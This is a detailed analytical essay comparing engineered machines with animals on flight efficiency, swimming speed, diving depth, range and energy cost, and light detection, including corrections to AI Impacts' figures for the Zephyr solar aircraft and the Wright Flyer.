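*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) combines an average ground speed of 12 metres per second with an energy use of 2.35 times the resting rate, or 50 watts. That is 0.45 joules of food energy for each kilogram carried one metre. At a glide ratio of 20, the work against drag alone would be 0.49 joules. This is more than the food supplies, so the bird must get the rest from the air. AI Impacts knew this and chose not to count energy that a flier takes from the air.

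Albatrosses get that energy by dynamic soaring. Wind is slower near the sea surface than a few metres up, so a bird that climbs into the wind and then turns and descends with it gains speed on each cycle. Albatrosses also ride the air that waves push upwards. Maywar et al. (2026) tagged 370 albatrosses of five species and found that using both wind and waves cut the number of wingbeats per hour by 89 to 93 per cent. Conners, Green and colleagues, in *Dynamic soaring decouples dynamic body acceleration and energetics in albatrosses*, fitted 26 birds of two smaller species with heart-rate loggers and found that the turns in soaring take energy, though far less than flapping.

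The same formula gives a rough estimate for an albatross in still air. If its glide ratio is 20 and its muscles are 30 per cent efficient, K is 6 and the score is 0.61 kg·m/J, the same as the middle figure for the 747-400. The exact match is a coincidence, because both inputs are assumptions. Glide ratios of 15 to 25 and muscle efficiencies of 20 to 30 per cent give scores from 0.3 to 0.8. Still, the estimate suggests that the bird and the jet are about equally efficient in powered flight.

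It is reasonable to treat harvesting wind as part of the albatross's design and count only the fuel it burns, but the same rule has to apply to machines. Glider pilots have flown more than 3,000 kilometres in a day on rising air, using no fuel after the launch. AI Impacts considered only self-powered fliers, but a motor glider that climbs under its own power and then soars would qualify, and it could easily beat 2.2. The albatross leads in the 2020 data because the sample includes a bird that specialises in soaring but no machine that does.

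### How much a better wing would help

The wing study by Walters and colleagues gives a figure of 65 per cent for ocean soarers, which is only a loose guide to lost performance. Lift-to-drag ratio rises with the square root of aspect ratio, so an albatross with 65 per cent of the best aspect ratio would still have 81 per cent of the best lift-to-drag ratio, other things being equal. A perfect wing would then improve its lift-to-drag ratio by about a quarter, which suggests that changing the wing's shape couldn't bring a tenfold gain.

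An extinct seabird, *Pelagornis sandersi*, probably came closer to the best shape. Walters and colleagues cite a conservative estimate of 13 for its aspect ratio, compared with 13.8 at the optimum. Among living birds, the results varied with how they fly. Swallows, flycatchers and other birds that catch insects in flight had wings more than 90 per cent similar to the best shape for that job, and penguins, which use their wings under water, averaged 83 per cent for agility. The University of Bristol put most birds, especially songbirds, in the middle or lower part of the range. In the insect study by Fadel and colleagues, the best theoretical wings had larger, rounder tips.

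### The Zephyr error

Zephyr, the solar aeroplane that AI Impacts added in 2022, has a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, which gives a K of about 1,100. No aircraft can achieve that in level flight. Even if all its energy went into thrust, Zephyr would need a glide ratio of at least 1,100. At that ratio, it could glide more than 23,000 km with its motors off from its normal height of about 21 km, which is over halfway round the Earth.

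AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) mistakenly divides the distance of the whole flight by the energy in a single battery charge, even though the Sun recharged the battery every day. The aircraft carries 24 kg of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or 37,600 kilojoules in all, and it flew 56,000 km in the summer of 2022. Dividing the distance by the stored energy gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule, and multiplying by the aircraft's mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule.

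The flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, according to the US Army statement that AI Impacts quotes. AI Impacts puts it at 26 days, which the statement gives as the previous record. The battery therefore supplied the aircraft for about 62 nights. If it ran flat each night, the score falls to 111.7 ÷ 62, or 1.8 kg·m/J. This is still too high because it leaves out the solar power that drove the propellers by day. If days and nights were equally long and took equal power, the score would be about 0.9, giving a K of 9.

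These figures are approximate. The battery may have kept some charge in reserve, which would raise the score, and it also powered the payload. Zephyr often flies against the wind to stay over one place, so its distance over the ground may understate how far it flew through the air. None of these corrections could make up a factor of 60. Counting the sunlight that fell on the solar cells, instead of the electricity they produced, would make the score several times lower.

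The albatross's score counts all the food that the bird burned on the way, and the equivalent for Zephyr is all the electricity that its motors used. AI Impacts might defend its figure by saying that it left out sunlight for Zephyr just as it left out wind for the albatross. But if only the first charge counts, Zephyr's score rises with every extra day in the air, even though the aircraft is the same.

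With the correction, the claim that engineers win a hundredfold no longer holds. Even the published figures supported only about fiftyfold, since 111.7 is 51 times 2.2. At 0.9, Zephyr would be the best machine in the sample, but the albatross, at 1.4 to 3.0, would still be ahead by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.3. This is close to the original result in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which put the best animal 2 to 8 times ahead of the best machine. *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced it, summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won".

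The correction also lowers Zephyr's distance per unit of energy from 1,490 metres per kilojoule to at most 24, below the 32 of the Spirit of Butts' Farm. The butterfly's lead therefore returns from the 200-fold given in 2022 to the original 3,000- to 20,000-fold.

In the 2020 version of the page, all eleven fliers fell within a factor of 100 on mass times distance per energy. AI Impacts took this as some evidence of a natural band that more determined efforts would not easily escape. The formula explains the band, because lift-to-drag ratios range from about 1 to a few dozen and engines and muscles waste most of their energy. AI Impacts could have caught the mistake when a twelfth flier scored 37 times above the top of the band, but it kept the figure and removed the argument about the band from the page.

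### How long the efficiency gap lasted

The aeroplanes in the study, taken in date order, also show roughly how efficiency has changed. The last two columns compare each aeroplane with the albatross's published score of 2.2 and with the still-air estimate of 0.61.

| Aeroplane | First flown | kg·m/J | K | Share of albatross's score | Share of still-air estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer, as published | 1903 | 0.042 | 0.4 | 2% | 7% |
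| Wright Flyer, using airspeed | 1903 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 6% | 21% |
| Wright Model B | 1910 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 4% | 13% |
| Vickers Vimy | 1917 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 8% | 28% |
| P-51 Mustang | 1940 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 17% | 62% |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 28% | 100% |

The Wright Flyer has two rows because its published figure is too low. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) used the aeroplane's ground speed into the headwind, 4.4 metres per second, when its airspeed was about three times as high. The resulting K of 0.4 is implausible. With the 24.5 per cent engine efficiency that AI Impacts assumed, it implies a glide ratio of about 1.7 before propeller losses, and an aeroplane that bad could not have flown on the Wrights' small engine. Using the airspeed raises the score to about 0.13. That is higher than the score of the 1910 Model B, but the Model B's figure depends on a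 guess in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (2020) that its engine was between 15 and 30 per cent efficient, and the two aeroplanes' ranges overlap.

The first aeroplane was about a fifth as efficient as an albatross would be in still air, and about a seventeenth as efficient as a real albatross, which uses the wind. Aeroplane efficiency then rose by about 3 per cent a year until 1940 and 1 per cent a year from 1940 to 1988. Better engines account for about 70 per cent of the improvement in jet efficiency over recent decades and better aerodynamics for about 25 per cent, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Trends in Fuel Efficiency, Selected Passenger Jet Planes*.

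The study does not show how much energy the record-breaking aeroplanes used when they passed the birds. The Model B, which flew a year before aeroplanes matched the common swift's speed in 1911, was about an eighth as efficient as an albatross in still air. The P-51, which flew six years before an aeroplane beat the bar-tailed godwit's distance in 1946, was already 62 per cent as efficient as the albatross. Aeroplanes were therefore much less efficient when they matched birds' speed than when they matched their distance, which engineers could not do without saving fuel.

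The first aeroplane in the table to match the still-air albatross is the 747-400. By that comparison, efficiency lagged parity in speed by 77 years and parity in distance by 42. If the albatross's efficiency is at the low end of its range, the P-51 had matched it by 1940, which cuts the lag behind speed to 29 years and removes the lag behind distance. An aeroplane outside the sample could also have matched the albatross before the 747-400. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of 30 to 80 years after parity in speed, and the lag could be longer if the albatross's efficiency is at the high end.

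No fuel-burning aeroplane in the study has matched the albatross's published score. Encyclopedia.pub's *Fuel Economy in Aircraft* (2022), a reposted wiki article, reports that the fuel burn of new aircraft fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1968 and 2014. At that rate, starting from the 747-400, an airliner would reach the albatross's 2.2 in about 2086. It would probably take longer, because Transport & Environment's *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* finds that the yearly gains are shrinking. An airliner with a K of 22 would have to turn half its fuel energy into thrust and glide 44 metres for each metre of height, more than twice as far as a 747. If gliders count, though, the lag was short, since pilots were soaring for hundreds of kilometres by the 1930s.

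### Robots the size of insects

Comparing insect-sized robots with insects avoids the large difference in size between a butterfly and a jumbo jet. Most of these robots hover without covering any distance, so engineers compare the mass they hold up per watt.

The RoboBee X-Wing, a robot weighing about a quarter of a gram, matched bees on this measure in 2019. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* puts both at 2 to 2.5 grams per watt. The robot flew without a wire, but it needed light about three times as bright as the Sun. Its figure counts only the electricity it used, not the light its solar cells failed to convert.

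Newer robots do more and use more power. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram machine with its own sensors and processor. It flew round obstacles for 30 seconds and landed on a sunflower while a person steered and a desktop computer did the calculations. It also hovered for ten seconds using only its onboard processor. Its artificial muscles draw 2.04 watts and its electronics another 0.12, so it holds up 0.6 grams per watt, between a quarter and a third of the figure for bees. Part of the gap is due to size, because the robot weighs about ten times as much as a honeybee and heavier fliers generally need more power per gram to hover. The robot still gets its power through a wire, and Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling its weight.

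MIT News reported in December 2025 that microrobots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could fly with speed and agility comparable to those of insects, and that one had turned ten somersaults in 11 seconds. A new controller had made the robot about 5.5 times as fast as in the group's best earlier demonstrations. If agility is the measure of parity, insect-sized robots may already have reached it, though they use perhaps three or four times as much power per gram as a bee and carry none of their own energy.

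Aerodynamic efficiency falls quickly as flying machines get smaller. In *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, Sui, Yue and colleagues describe a 21-milligram robot with a spinning wing 9.4 millimetres across, driven by an external alternating magnetic field. Its lift-to-drag ratio is 0.7, compared with about 19 for a 747. Even with a perfect motor, a flier with that ratio could not score above 0.07 kg·m/J, so a low score at this size is weak evidence about the engineers' skill.

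No robot yet allows a fair comparison with the monarch butterfly. According to *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026), the lightest butterfly-like robot to sustain flight on its own battery has a wingspan of 60 cm and weighs 43 times as much as a monarch. Its designers tried to shrink every part of a prototype of about 50 grams in proportion, but the motors, circuit board and battery could not be shrunk continuously with the wings.

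## Swimming: speed, depth, range and energy

The date when machines matched animals in water depends heavily on which machine is compared and how the animal was measured. Steamships were faster than sailfish by 1860, but submarines were not until 1938, according to the best estimate of the fish's speed. If the higher speed still repeated in popular accounts were correct, neither would have matched the sailfish yet.

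### How fast a sailfish swims

The claim that sailfish exceed 100 km/h comes from anglers, who judged the speed of hooked fish. Early estimates put it at about 35 metres per second (m/s), or 126 km/h. Svendsen, Domenici and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum swimming speeds of sailfish and three other large marine predatory fish*, tested this on 21 freshly caught fish, four of them sailfish. Within five minutes of killing each fish, they gave its swimming muscle an electric shock and timed the contraction. A fish must contract the muscles on each side once per tail beat, so

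top speed = distance per tail beat ÷ (2 × contraction time)

Sailfish muscle took 68.5 milliseconds to contract, which allows just over seven tail beats a second. A sailfish moves about 0.76 of its length per beat, and the fish in the sample averaged 1.47 metres from head to tail fork. That gives a speed of 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), about a quarter of the old figure of 35 m/s. To reach 35 m/s at the same beat rate, a sailfish would have to travel more than three body lengths per beat, and fish rarely exceed one.

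Four dead fish are a small sample, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Muscle working against water may contract more slowly than it did in the test. But muscle nearer the head contracts faster and would give 11.5 m/s, and water at 36°C might allow 16.6 m/s. Svendsen and colleagues think speeds above 10 to 15 m/s are unlikely because of cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form in the low pressure around a fast-moving fin and damage its tissue. An earlier study of sailfish hunting sardines, using video and motion sensors, found a maximum of 8.2 m/s, which supports the lower estimate.

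*Swimming with robots* (Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the old figure, a BBC programme's claim that sailfish have pulled line off a reel at over 100 km/h. The fastest swimmer may not be a fish. *Locomotion and hunting strategies of large vertebrate predators in pelagic waters* (Domenici, Spina and Jourdain, 2026) lists speeds of 12.5 and 15.5 m/s for killer whales, although the higher value is slightly above the cavitation limit that the paper accepts.

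### When ships, torpedoes and submarines passed the fish

The lags in brackets are in years and start from a French paddle steamer of 1783, Robert Whitehead's first torpedo of 1866, or the French *Plongeur* of 1863, the first engine-powered submarine.

| Speed to match | Steamships | Torpedoes | Submarines, under water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailfish, 2016 estimate: 8.3 m/s (16 knots) | by 1860 (at most 77) | about 1876 (10) | 1938 (75) |
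| Killer whale: 15.5 m/s (30 knots) | by 1897 (at most 114) | by 1910 (at most 44) | 1960s (about 100) |
| Sailfish, old claim: 35 m/s (68 knots) | not reached | by 1977 (at most 111) | not reached |

The steamship dates come from Irish Sea mail steamers, which made about 18 knots on trial in 1860, and from the experimental *Turbinia*, which reached about 34 knots in 1897. A Japanese experimental submarine made 21 knots under water in 1938. The torpedo and later submarine dates are less certain because navies kept many trial results secret.

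Early submarines were slow under water because they ran on batteries when submerged, as their engines needed air. Navies also designed them to spend most of their time on the surface. A torpedo carried compressed air for a run of only a few minutes and had no crew to keep alive, which helps explain why it became faster than the sailfish some 60 years before a submarine did.

The fastest steamships and the fastest known submarine both reached about 23 m/s, two thirds of the speed once claimed for sailfish. A petrol-driven racing boat exceeded 35 m/s in 1921, but it skimmed over the water with most of its hull in the air. The Soviet Shkval torpedo, which is powered by a rocket and travels inside a bubble of gas, also exceeded 35 m/s by 1977. Its designers used cavitation, the effect that probably limits how fast fish can swim.

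Sailing ships exceeded the speed of the fish before 1860. In December 1854 the clipper *Champion of the Seas* reportedly averaged about 20 knots for a whole day. Measuring the lag for ships in general would mean starting in prehistory, when nobody recorded speeds.

Small vehicles built for science are much slower than any of these. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which have no crew or cable, usually survey the seabed at about 2 m/s, a quarter of the sailfish's speed. Their designers chose that speed to save energy, so it is weak evidence of how fast engineers could make them.

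### Depth

The deepest recorded dive by a whale is 2,992 metres, by a Cuvier's beaked whale tagged off California. The deepest fish on film is a snailfish, recorded at 8,336 metres in a trench south of Japan in 2022.

William Beebe and Otis Barton descended 923 metres in 1934 in the bathysphere, a steel ball hanging from a ship by a cable. That was 31 per cent of the whale's depth. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard then designed the bathyscaphe, which needed no cable. Its crew sat in a steel ball under a large float of petrol, which is lighter than water, and dropped iron weights to rise. His *Trieste* passed the whale's depth in September 1953 by reaching 3,150 metres. In January 1960 his son Jacques and the American naval officer Don Walsh took it to the bottom of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known part of the ocean, at about 10,900 metres.

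After the bathysphere's first crewed dives in 1930, engineers took 23 years to reach the whale's depth and 30 to reach the fish's. In 1954 a French bathyscaphe stopped just short of half the snailfish's depth. After the US Navy bought the *Trieste* and fitted a stronger cabin, the vessel passed the halfway mark in November 1959 and reached the bottom only about ten weeks later.

No machine can dive twice as deep as the snailfish, because the ocean is not deep enough. Small crustaceans live at the bottom of the Challenger Deep, so if they are the benchmark instead, engineers can only match evolution's depth.

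The date of crossing depends on which machine is counted. The deepest dive by a combat submarine, made by a Soviet vessel in the 1980s, was about 1,020 metres, a third of the whale's. The Russian AUV *Vityaz-D* passed the snailfish's depth in 2020, reaching 10,028 metres. Sailors lowered a weight on a wire to about 8,500 metres in 1874, but a sinking weight, like a cannonball that flies faster than a falcon, is a poor comparison for an animal that swims.

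### Range

The silver eel is a good animal to compare with a battery-powered vehicle for range, because both must finish their journey on the energy they start with. The eel eats nothing on its way from Europe to its spawning ground, some 5,500 to 6,000 km away. According to Phillips, Haroutunian and colleagues, in *Nature in Engineering for Monitoring the Oceans*, a small vehicle called Seaglider had covered more than 4,900 km, about 90 per cent of the eel's 5,500. Another glider crossed the Atlantic in 2009, covering about 7,400 km. Ocean currents helped it, while the 5,500 km comes from eels swimming against a flow in a laboratory tunnel, so the glider's lead is smaller than these distances suggest.

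Grey whales probably have a longer range than the eel. One tagged whale swam about 22,500 km from Russia to Mexico and back, and grey whales eat little while away from their feeding grounds. No glider has clearly beaten that distance on one battery. A nuclear submarine had beaten it by 1960, when USS *Triton* travelled more than 49,000 km around the world under water.

### Energy

Phillips and colleagues compared the energy use of marine animals and AUVs, using 56 data points for animals and 22 for vehicles. Their measure is the cost of transport, here in joules per kilogram per metre, so a lower figure is better:

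cost of transport = (propulsion power + hotel power) ÷ (mass × speed)

Hotel power is the power a vehicle's computers and sensors use regardless of its speed. The equivalent in an animal is its resting metabolism. The comparison uses each swimmer's most economical speed, so the speeds differ.

A typical AUV used less than a quarter as much energy as a marine mammal of the same size. Phillips and colleagues conclude that AUVs are generally more efficient than animals, but their own trend lines suggest that most of the advantage over mammals disappears when the comparison is with a cold-blooded fish. At 100 kg, the lines give about 2.0 for a marine mammal, 0.7 for fish of the salmon family and 0.5 for a propeller-driven AUV, though the salmon figure is extrapolated from much smaller fish.

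The silver eel does better still. In the tunnel, eels averaging 0.9 kg used 3.45 megajoules per kilogram to swim 5,500 km, or 0.63 joules per kilogram per metre. Extending the AUV line down to that weight gives 1.9 joules per kilogram per metre, three times as much, though extending it that far is risky.

The vehicles' figures also count only the energy stored in the battery. Generating that electricity from fuel typically takes two or three times as much energy, which would put the 100 kg AUV's figure above the salmon's but still below the mammal's. Each vehicle's mass includes the seawater inside its hull, which lowers its energy use per kilogram.

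Motors account for much of the machines' remaining advantage. Phillips and colleagues cite an efficiency of 0.9 for a false killer whale's tail, compared with about 0.7 for a propeller. But the whale loses about half the energy in its food converting it into a form that muscle can use, and at least half the rest in the muscle, which leaves about 22 per cent for propulsion. A good motor, gearbox and propeller together deliver 53 per cent. The eel can still travel far because fat stores about 80 times as much energy per kilogram as the lithium batteries in the comparison.

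### Slow gliders and the cost of standing still

An underwater glider moves without a propeller by pumping fluid to make itself slightly heavier or lighter than water. Its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward movement. At best, this is about as efficient as a good propeller system. Gliders use little energy mainly because they travel at only 0.3 to 0.4 m/s and their electronics draw about one watt.

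By a rough calculation, a glider's electronics can use more energy than its propulsion. If propulsion power scales with speed^2.8, as Phillips and colleagues give for turbulent flow, the cost of transport is lowest when propulsion uses 1/1.8 of the hotel power, or a little over half. At that ratio, a 60 kg glider with a hotel power of one watt, moving at 0.35 m/s, uses about 0.05 joules per kilogram per metre on electronics and 0.03 on propulsion. The total is about a tenth of the value on the salmon line at that weight.

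If the same glider carried a 15-watt navigation instrument in place of its one-watt electronics, the instrument alone would use 0.7 joules per kilogram per metre at the same speed, almost as much as the salmon's total. Speeding up to the new optimum would lower the glider's total to about 0.4, still more than five times the original figure, with the same hull and wings. Hotel power, the power used for everything except propulsion, varies even more among actual AUVs, from about one watt to about a thousand.

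Resting metabolism similarly distorts the animal figures, because cost of transport includes energy that animals use for things other than swimming. Marine mammals use about ten times as much non-propulsive power as AUVs of similar mass, partly to keep warm. Phillips and colleagues cite work by the biologist Terrie Williams showing that most of the gap between mammals and salmon disappears once the energy used to keep warm is excluded. Eels have a lower cost of transport than trout of similar size despite swimming less efficiently, probably because they use so little energy at rest.

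Subtracting these overheads would isolate the energy used for swimming, but a vehicle needs its electronics to navigate and an animal needs its metabolism to stay alive. The measure also favours large bodies. The Conversation's *Jellyfish are the most energy efficient swimmers, new metric confirms* describes an alternative from mechanical engineer Neelesh Patankar that allows comparisons between animals of very different sizes.

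Straight-line efficiency leaves out much of what animals do well. Haroutunian (2014), who also worked on the energy comparison, found marine animals significantly more capable than AUVs. *Advantages of aquatic animals as models for bio-inspired drones* also concludes that animals still swim better than current AUVs.

### Gray's paradox

In 1936 the British zoologist James Gray calculated that a dolphin swimming at high speed needed seven times as much power per kilogram of muscle as a human could produce. Either dolphin muscle was far more powerful than human muscle or the drag was much lower than he had assumed. Gray suggested that water might flow past the dolphin without turbulence. If so, evolution had solved a problem that ship designers had not, and the idea led to decades of research.

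Gray's comparison was faulty. *Measurement of time-varying kinematics of a dolphin in burst accelerating swimming* explains that he took the dolphin's speed, 10.1 m/s, from a seven-second sprint, but took human power from oarsmen who rowed for three to five minutes. Muscles produce much more power in a short burst. Trained cyclists, for example, can produce about three times as much power for a few seconds as for five minutes. Adjusting for that difference would reduce Gray's factor of seven to a little over two.

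The assumed speed of 10.1 m/s may also have been too high. Rohr, Fish and Gilpatrick (2002), in *Maximum Swim Speeds of Captive and Free-Ranging Delphinids*, write that false assumptions about top speed had guided research on dolphins. Domenici and colleagues list a maximum of about 8.2 m/s. Swimming at 10.1 m/s takes about 1.8 times as much power as swimming at 8.2 m/s, so using the lower speed would leave a gap of only a factor of about 1.3. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't assume special muscle or skin.

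*Power and speed of swimming dolphins* (1987) found that the fastest steady speeds measured were consistent with ordinary drag and a plausible metabolic rate. Reviews in 1999 and 2006 found no evidence of a special drag-reducing mechanism. According to Discover's *Why Michael Phelps Will Never Swim Faster Than a Dolphin*, the biologist Frank Fish told reporters that dolphins "always had the muscles to do this."

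Gray's error, like the anglers' figure for the sailfish, made evolution look further ahead of engineers than it was. Better measurements have mostly raised the records of birds, but careful measurement is more likely to lower an astonishing figure reported for a fish or dolphin.

### Robots that swim like fish

Engineers have published more than 2,500 papers on robotic fish design. Most of the robots beat their tails no more than three times a second and swim at up to 1.5 body lengths per second. Zhu, White and colleagues (2019) built a faster one, the 25.5 cm Tunabot, described in *Tuna robotics*. It beat its tail up to 15 times a second and swam at 4.0 body lengths per second, or about 1 m/s. The fastest tail beat the team recorded in metre-long tuna was 10 times a second.

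At the same rate of tail beats, a mackerel swam nearly twice as fast as the Tunabot. The robot's stiff tail met the water at angles of up to 50 degrees, while the mackerel's flexible tail mostly stayed within 20, where it produces thrust more efficiently. At its most economical speed the robot used 3.9 joules per metre, about nine times the 0.44 that Zhu and colleagues give for tuna. A salmon of the robot's weight would use about 0.9 by the trend line above, so by either comparison the robot used at least four times as much energy as a fish.

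In *Tunabot Flex*, White, Lauder and Bart-Smith (2021) added joints to the tail. The most flexible version reached 4.6 body lengths per second with only eight tail beats a second, and flexibility cut the minimum cost of transport by 53 per cent. At every speed tested, its cost of transport was less than about three times that of yellowfin tuna. Many earlier robots used ten to 10,000 times as much energy as tuna.

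The 32 cm robotic fish iSplash-II swam faster than the Tunabots. Engineers at the University of Essex reported in 2014 that it reached 3.7 m/s, or 11.6 body lengths per second. Svendsen and colleagues estimate the burst speed of a typical fish as 0.4 m/s plus 7.4 m/s for each metre of length. By this formula, iSplash-II was about a third faster than a typical fish of its length, while Tunabot Flex was only half as fast as one of its own length. Engineers may therefore have matched the speed of typical fish of iSplash-II's size about 20 years after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built its robotic tuna in the mid-1990s. Some small fish exceed 20 body lengths per second, so iSplash-II did not match the fastest fish relative to body length.

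Recent robots have mostly aimed at versatility. *Adaptive multimodal swimming gaits in a reconfigurable modular soft robotic fish* (2026) describes a soft robot that can change how much of its body bends. Tested at one to five beats a second, it swam fastest when it moved like a tuna, with the bending concentrated near the tail. *OmniFish* (2026) compares five ways of swimming in one soft robot. Moving only the tail, as a boxfish does, was the fastest and most efficient, and the tuna-like style came second.

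Another robot can change the inertia of the rear of its body as it swims. The flow measurements in *Decoupled Online-Inertia-Tunable Robotic Fish* (2026) imply that its speed multiplied by its length reached about 0.19 square metres per second, compared with 0.30 for Tunabot Flex. It could have swum faster than Tunabot Flex in metres per second only if it is shorter than about 16 cm. None of these three designs has clearly beaten the speeds reached in 2014 or 2021.

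Laboratory tests may also make such robots look more efficient than they would be at sea. The first Tunabot drew power through a cable, and threads held it level, though it could move freely forwards and sideways. *Tethering and depth of submergence affect the swimming performance of undulatory robots* (2026) reports that an eel-like robot held in place at the surface swam about as fast as a free one but used less energy, because the mount stopped its body from rolling.

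Swimming deeper, by contrast, makes a robot more efficient, because near the surface it wastes energy making waves. The eel-like robot became more than 10 per cent faster and more efficient when fully submerged. In *Quantifying the Leaping Motion Using a Self-Propelled Bionic Robotic Dolphin Platform*, a robotic dolphin needed 89 watts to swim at about 1.5 m/s at the surface, but only 49 watts at a depth of 25 cm. Its top speed at the surface was less than a fifth of a real dolphin's.

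## Light detection: from film to single-photon detectors

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, which limits how well anything can detect it. By the late 1930s engineers had tubes that registered a larger share of the photons reaching them than the human eye does, and the best detectors now register almost all of them. No camera yet matches the eye's overall performance while using as little power. Estimates of the shortfall range from a factor of 40 to a million, largely because people combine the same metrics in different ways.

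### Seven metrics and a ceiling

A light detector can be good or bad in several ways:

- Quantum efficiency is the share of arriving photons that it registers.
- Dark noise is the rate at which it gives false signals when there is no light.
- The smallest detectable flash is the number of photons it needs to respond on a stated share of trials.
- Resolution is the finest detail it can separate.
- Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the dimmest light it can handle.
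- Speed is the number of separate pictures it can take in a second.
- Power use is the energy it needs per second to do all this.

Quantum efficiency cannot exceed 100 per cent, because no detector can register more photons than arrive. If an animal's receptor registers 29 per cent of them, engineers can beat it by a factor of 3.4 at most, whereas aeroplanes have flown at more than ten times the speed of the swift. The smallest detectable flash cannot be less than one photon. Dark noise cannot fall below zero, but a detector can keep getting closer to zero, so engineers can beat an animal on it by any factor.

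### How few photons a person can see

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) measured the faintest flash that people can see, in conditions that favoured the eye. Their observers adapted to the dark and viewed the flash 20 degrees from the centre of their vision, where rods, the receptors for dim light, are densest. According to Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, the flash was blue-green, one sixth of a degree across and a thousandth of a second long. The visibility of a flash that small and short depends only on its number of photons.

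The observers needed between 54 and 148 photons at the surface of the eye to see the flash 60 per cent of the time. The cornea reflects 4 per cent of these, the rest of the eye in front of the retina absorbs half of what remains, and at least 80 per cent of the light that reaches the retina passes through it. The receptors therefore absorbed at most 54 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 5 photons, at the low end of the range and about 14 at the high end.

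The flash covered about 240 rods, according to a retrospective on the experiment, *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*. If seven photons land at random among these rods, the chance that any rod catches two is about 8 per cent. People saw the flash much more often than that, so a rod must be able to respond to one photon. Electrical recordings from single rods later confirmed this in toads and monkeys.

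Hecht and colleagues also estimated the number of photons needed to see a flash without relying on the eye's light losses. The photon count of a faint flash varies randomly around its average. Because of this variation, the share of flashes people see rises more steeply with brightness when seeing requires more photons. The slope they found fitted a threshold of about five to seven. The Dutch physicist H. A. van der Velden used the same reasoning in the 1940s and got two.

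Part of the disagreement comes from how cautious the observers were. A monkey's rod gives a false signal about once every 170 seconds, and the eye adds up light over roughly 0.3 seconds, so 240 rods would produce at least one false signal in about a third of these intervals. Anyone who reported every signal would often report flashes that were not there, so careful observers wait for several signals before reporting one.

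Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether people can see a single photon. They used a crystal that occasionally splits a photon into a pair. One of the pair went towards the subject's eye and the other to a very sensitive camera. When the camera detected one photon, they knew that one had also gone towards the eye. Subjects heard two beeps, either of which might come with a photon, and had to say which one did.

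In 2,420 single-photon trials, three young men chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time. Guessing alone would do at least that well about once in 18 such experiments. When the subjects felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of these photons produced a signal in the retina, so even a perfect observer would have scored only about 53 per cent. The subjects also scored 50.5 per cent when the camera had detected no photon, just 1.1 percentage points below their single-photon score.

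*Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* gives estimates from a few to several tens for the smallest number of rod signals a person can detect, and raises the possibility that the retina's circuits filter out almost all single-photon signals. In ordinary tests of the faintest visible flash, the 2016 subjects needed about 73 photons at the eye, similar to other people. Mice needed only about 31 in one test, so the human eye is only a proxy for the best evolved performance.

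### How much of the light the eye registers

*Controllable stimulation of retinal rod cells using single photons* (2013) describes delivering single photons to individual frog rods through an optical fibre. About 29 per cent of the photons produced a response, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points.

The whole eye does worse because much of the light is lost before it reaches a rod. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2012) gives a quantum efficiency of 3 to 6 per cent when it is estimated from what people report seeing, and 10 to 30 per cent when it is calculated from the losses inside the eye. Nobody has fully explained the difference. The losses that Hecht and colleagues listed allow at most 9.6 per cent, just below the higher range. Five per cent is a reasonable figure for the share of light a person can use.

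Low dark noise is the more impressive achievement. A mammal's rod holds about 100 million molecules of rhodopsin, the pigment that absorbs light, and any of them can trigger a false signal if heat changes its shape. At one false signal per rod every 170 seconds, each molecule triggers one about once in 500 years at body temperature. The retrospective on Hecht's work gives 50,000 years for toads at room temperature, but its figures of 2 billion molecules and a false signal every 50 seconds imply about 3,000 years.

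### Rose's common scale

Albert Rose, a physicist who designed television tubes at the American electronics company RCA, worked out how to compare eyes, film and television on one scale. He set it out in papers of 1942, 1946 and 1948, using an ideal detector whose only defect is that it misses some of the photons. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A patch of a scene gives the detector N registered photons on average, and random variation makes the count differ from that by about √N.
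2. If the patch is brighter or darker than its surroundings by a fraction C, the difference in the count is C × N.
3. A viewer can pick out the patch reliably only if that difference is about five times the random variation, so C × N must be at least 5√N, and N must be at least 25 ÷ C².
4. N rises in proportion to the brightness of the scene B, the area of the patch (the square of its angular width α), the area of the lens (the square of its diameter D), the exposure time t and the quantum efficiency η.

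Together these give

B × C² × α² = constant ÷ (D² × t × η)

Seeing a black spot on white therefore takes 25 registered photons, a 10 per cent difference in brightness takes 2,500, and a 1 per cent difference takes 250,000. With the same lens, exposure time and quantum efficiency, a detector can get better at showing faint contrast, fine detail or dim scenes only by getting worse at one of the other two.

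Rose found that this law fitted published measurements of human vision over a brightness range of 100 million to one. The eye performed like an otherwise ideal detector with a quantum efficiency of 5 per cent in dim light and 0.5 per cent in bright light. The dim-light figure agrees well with the later behavioural estimates.

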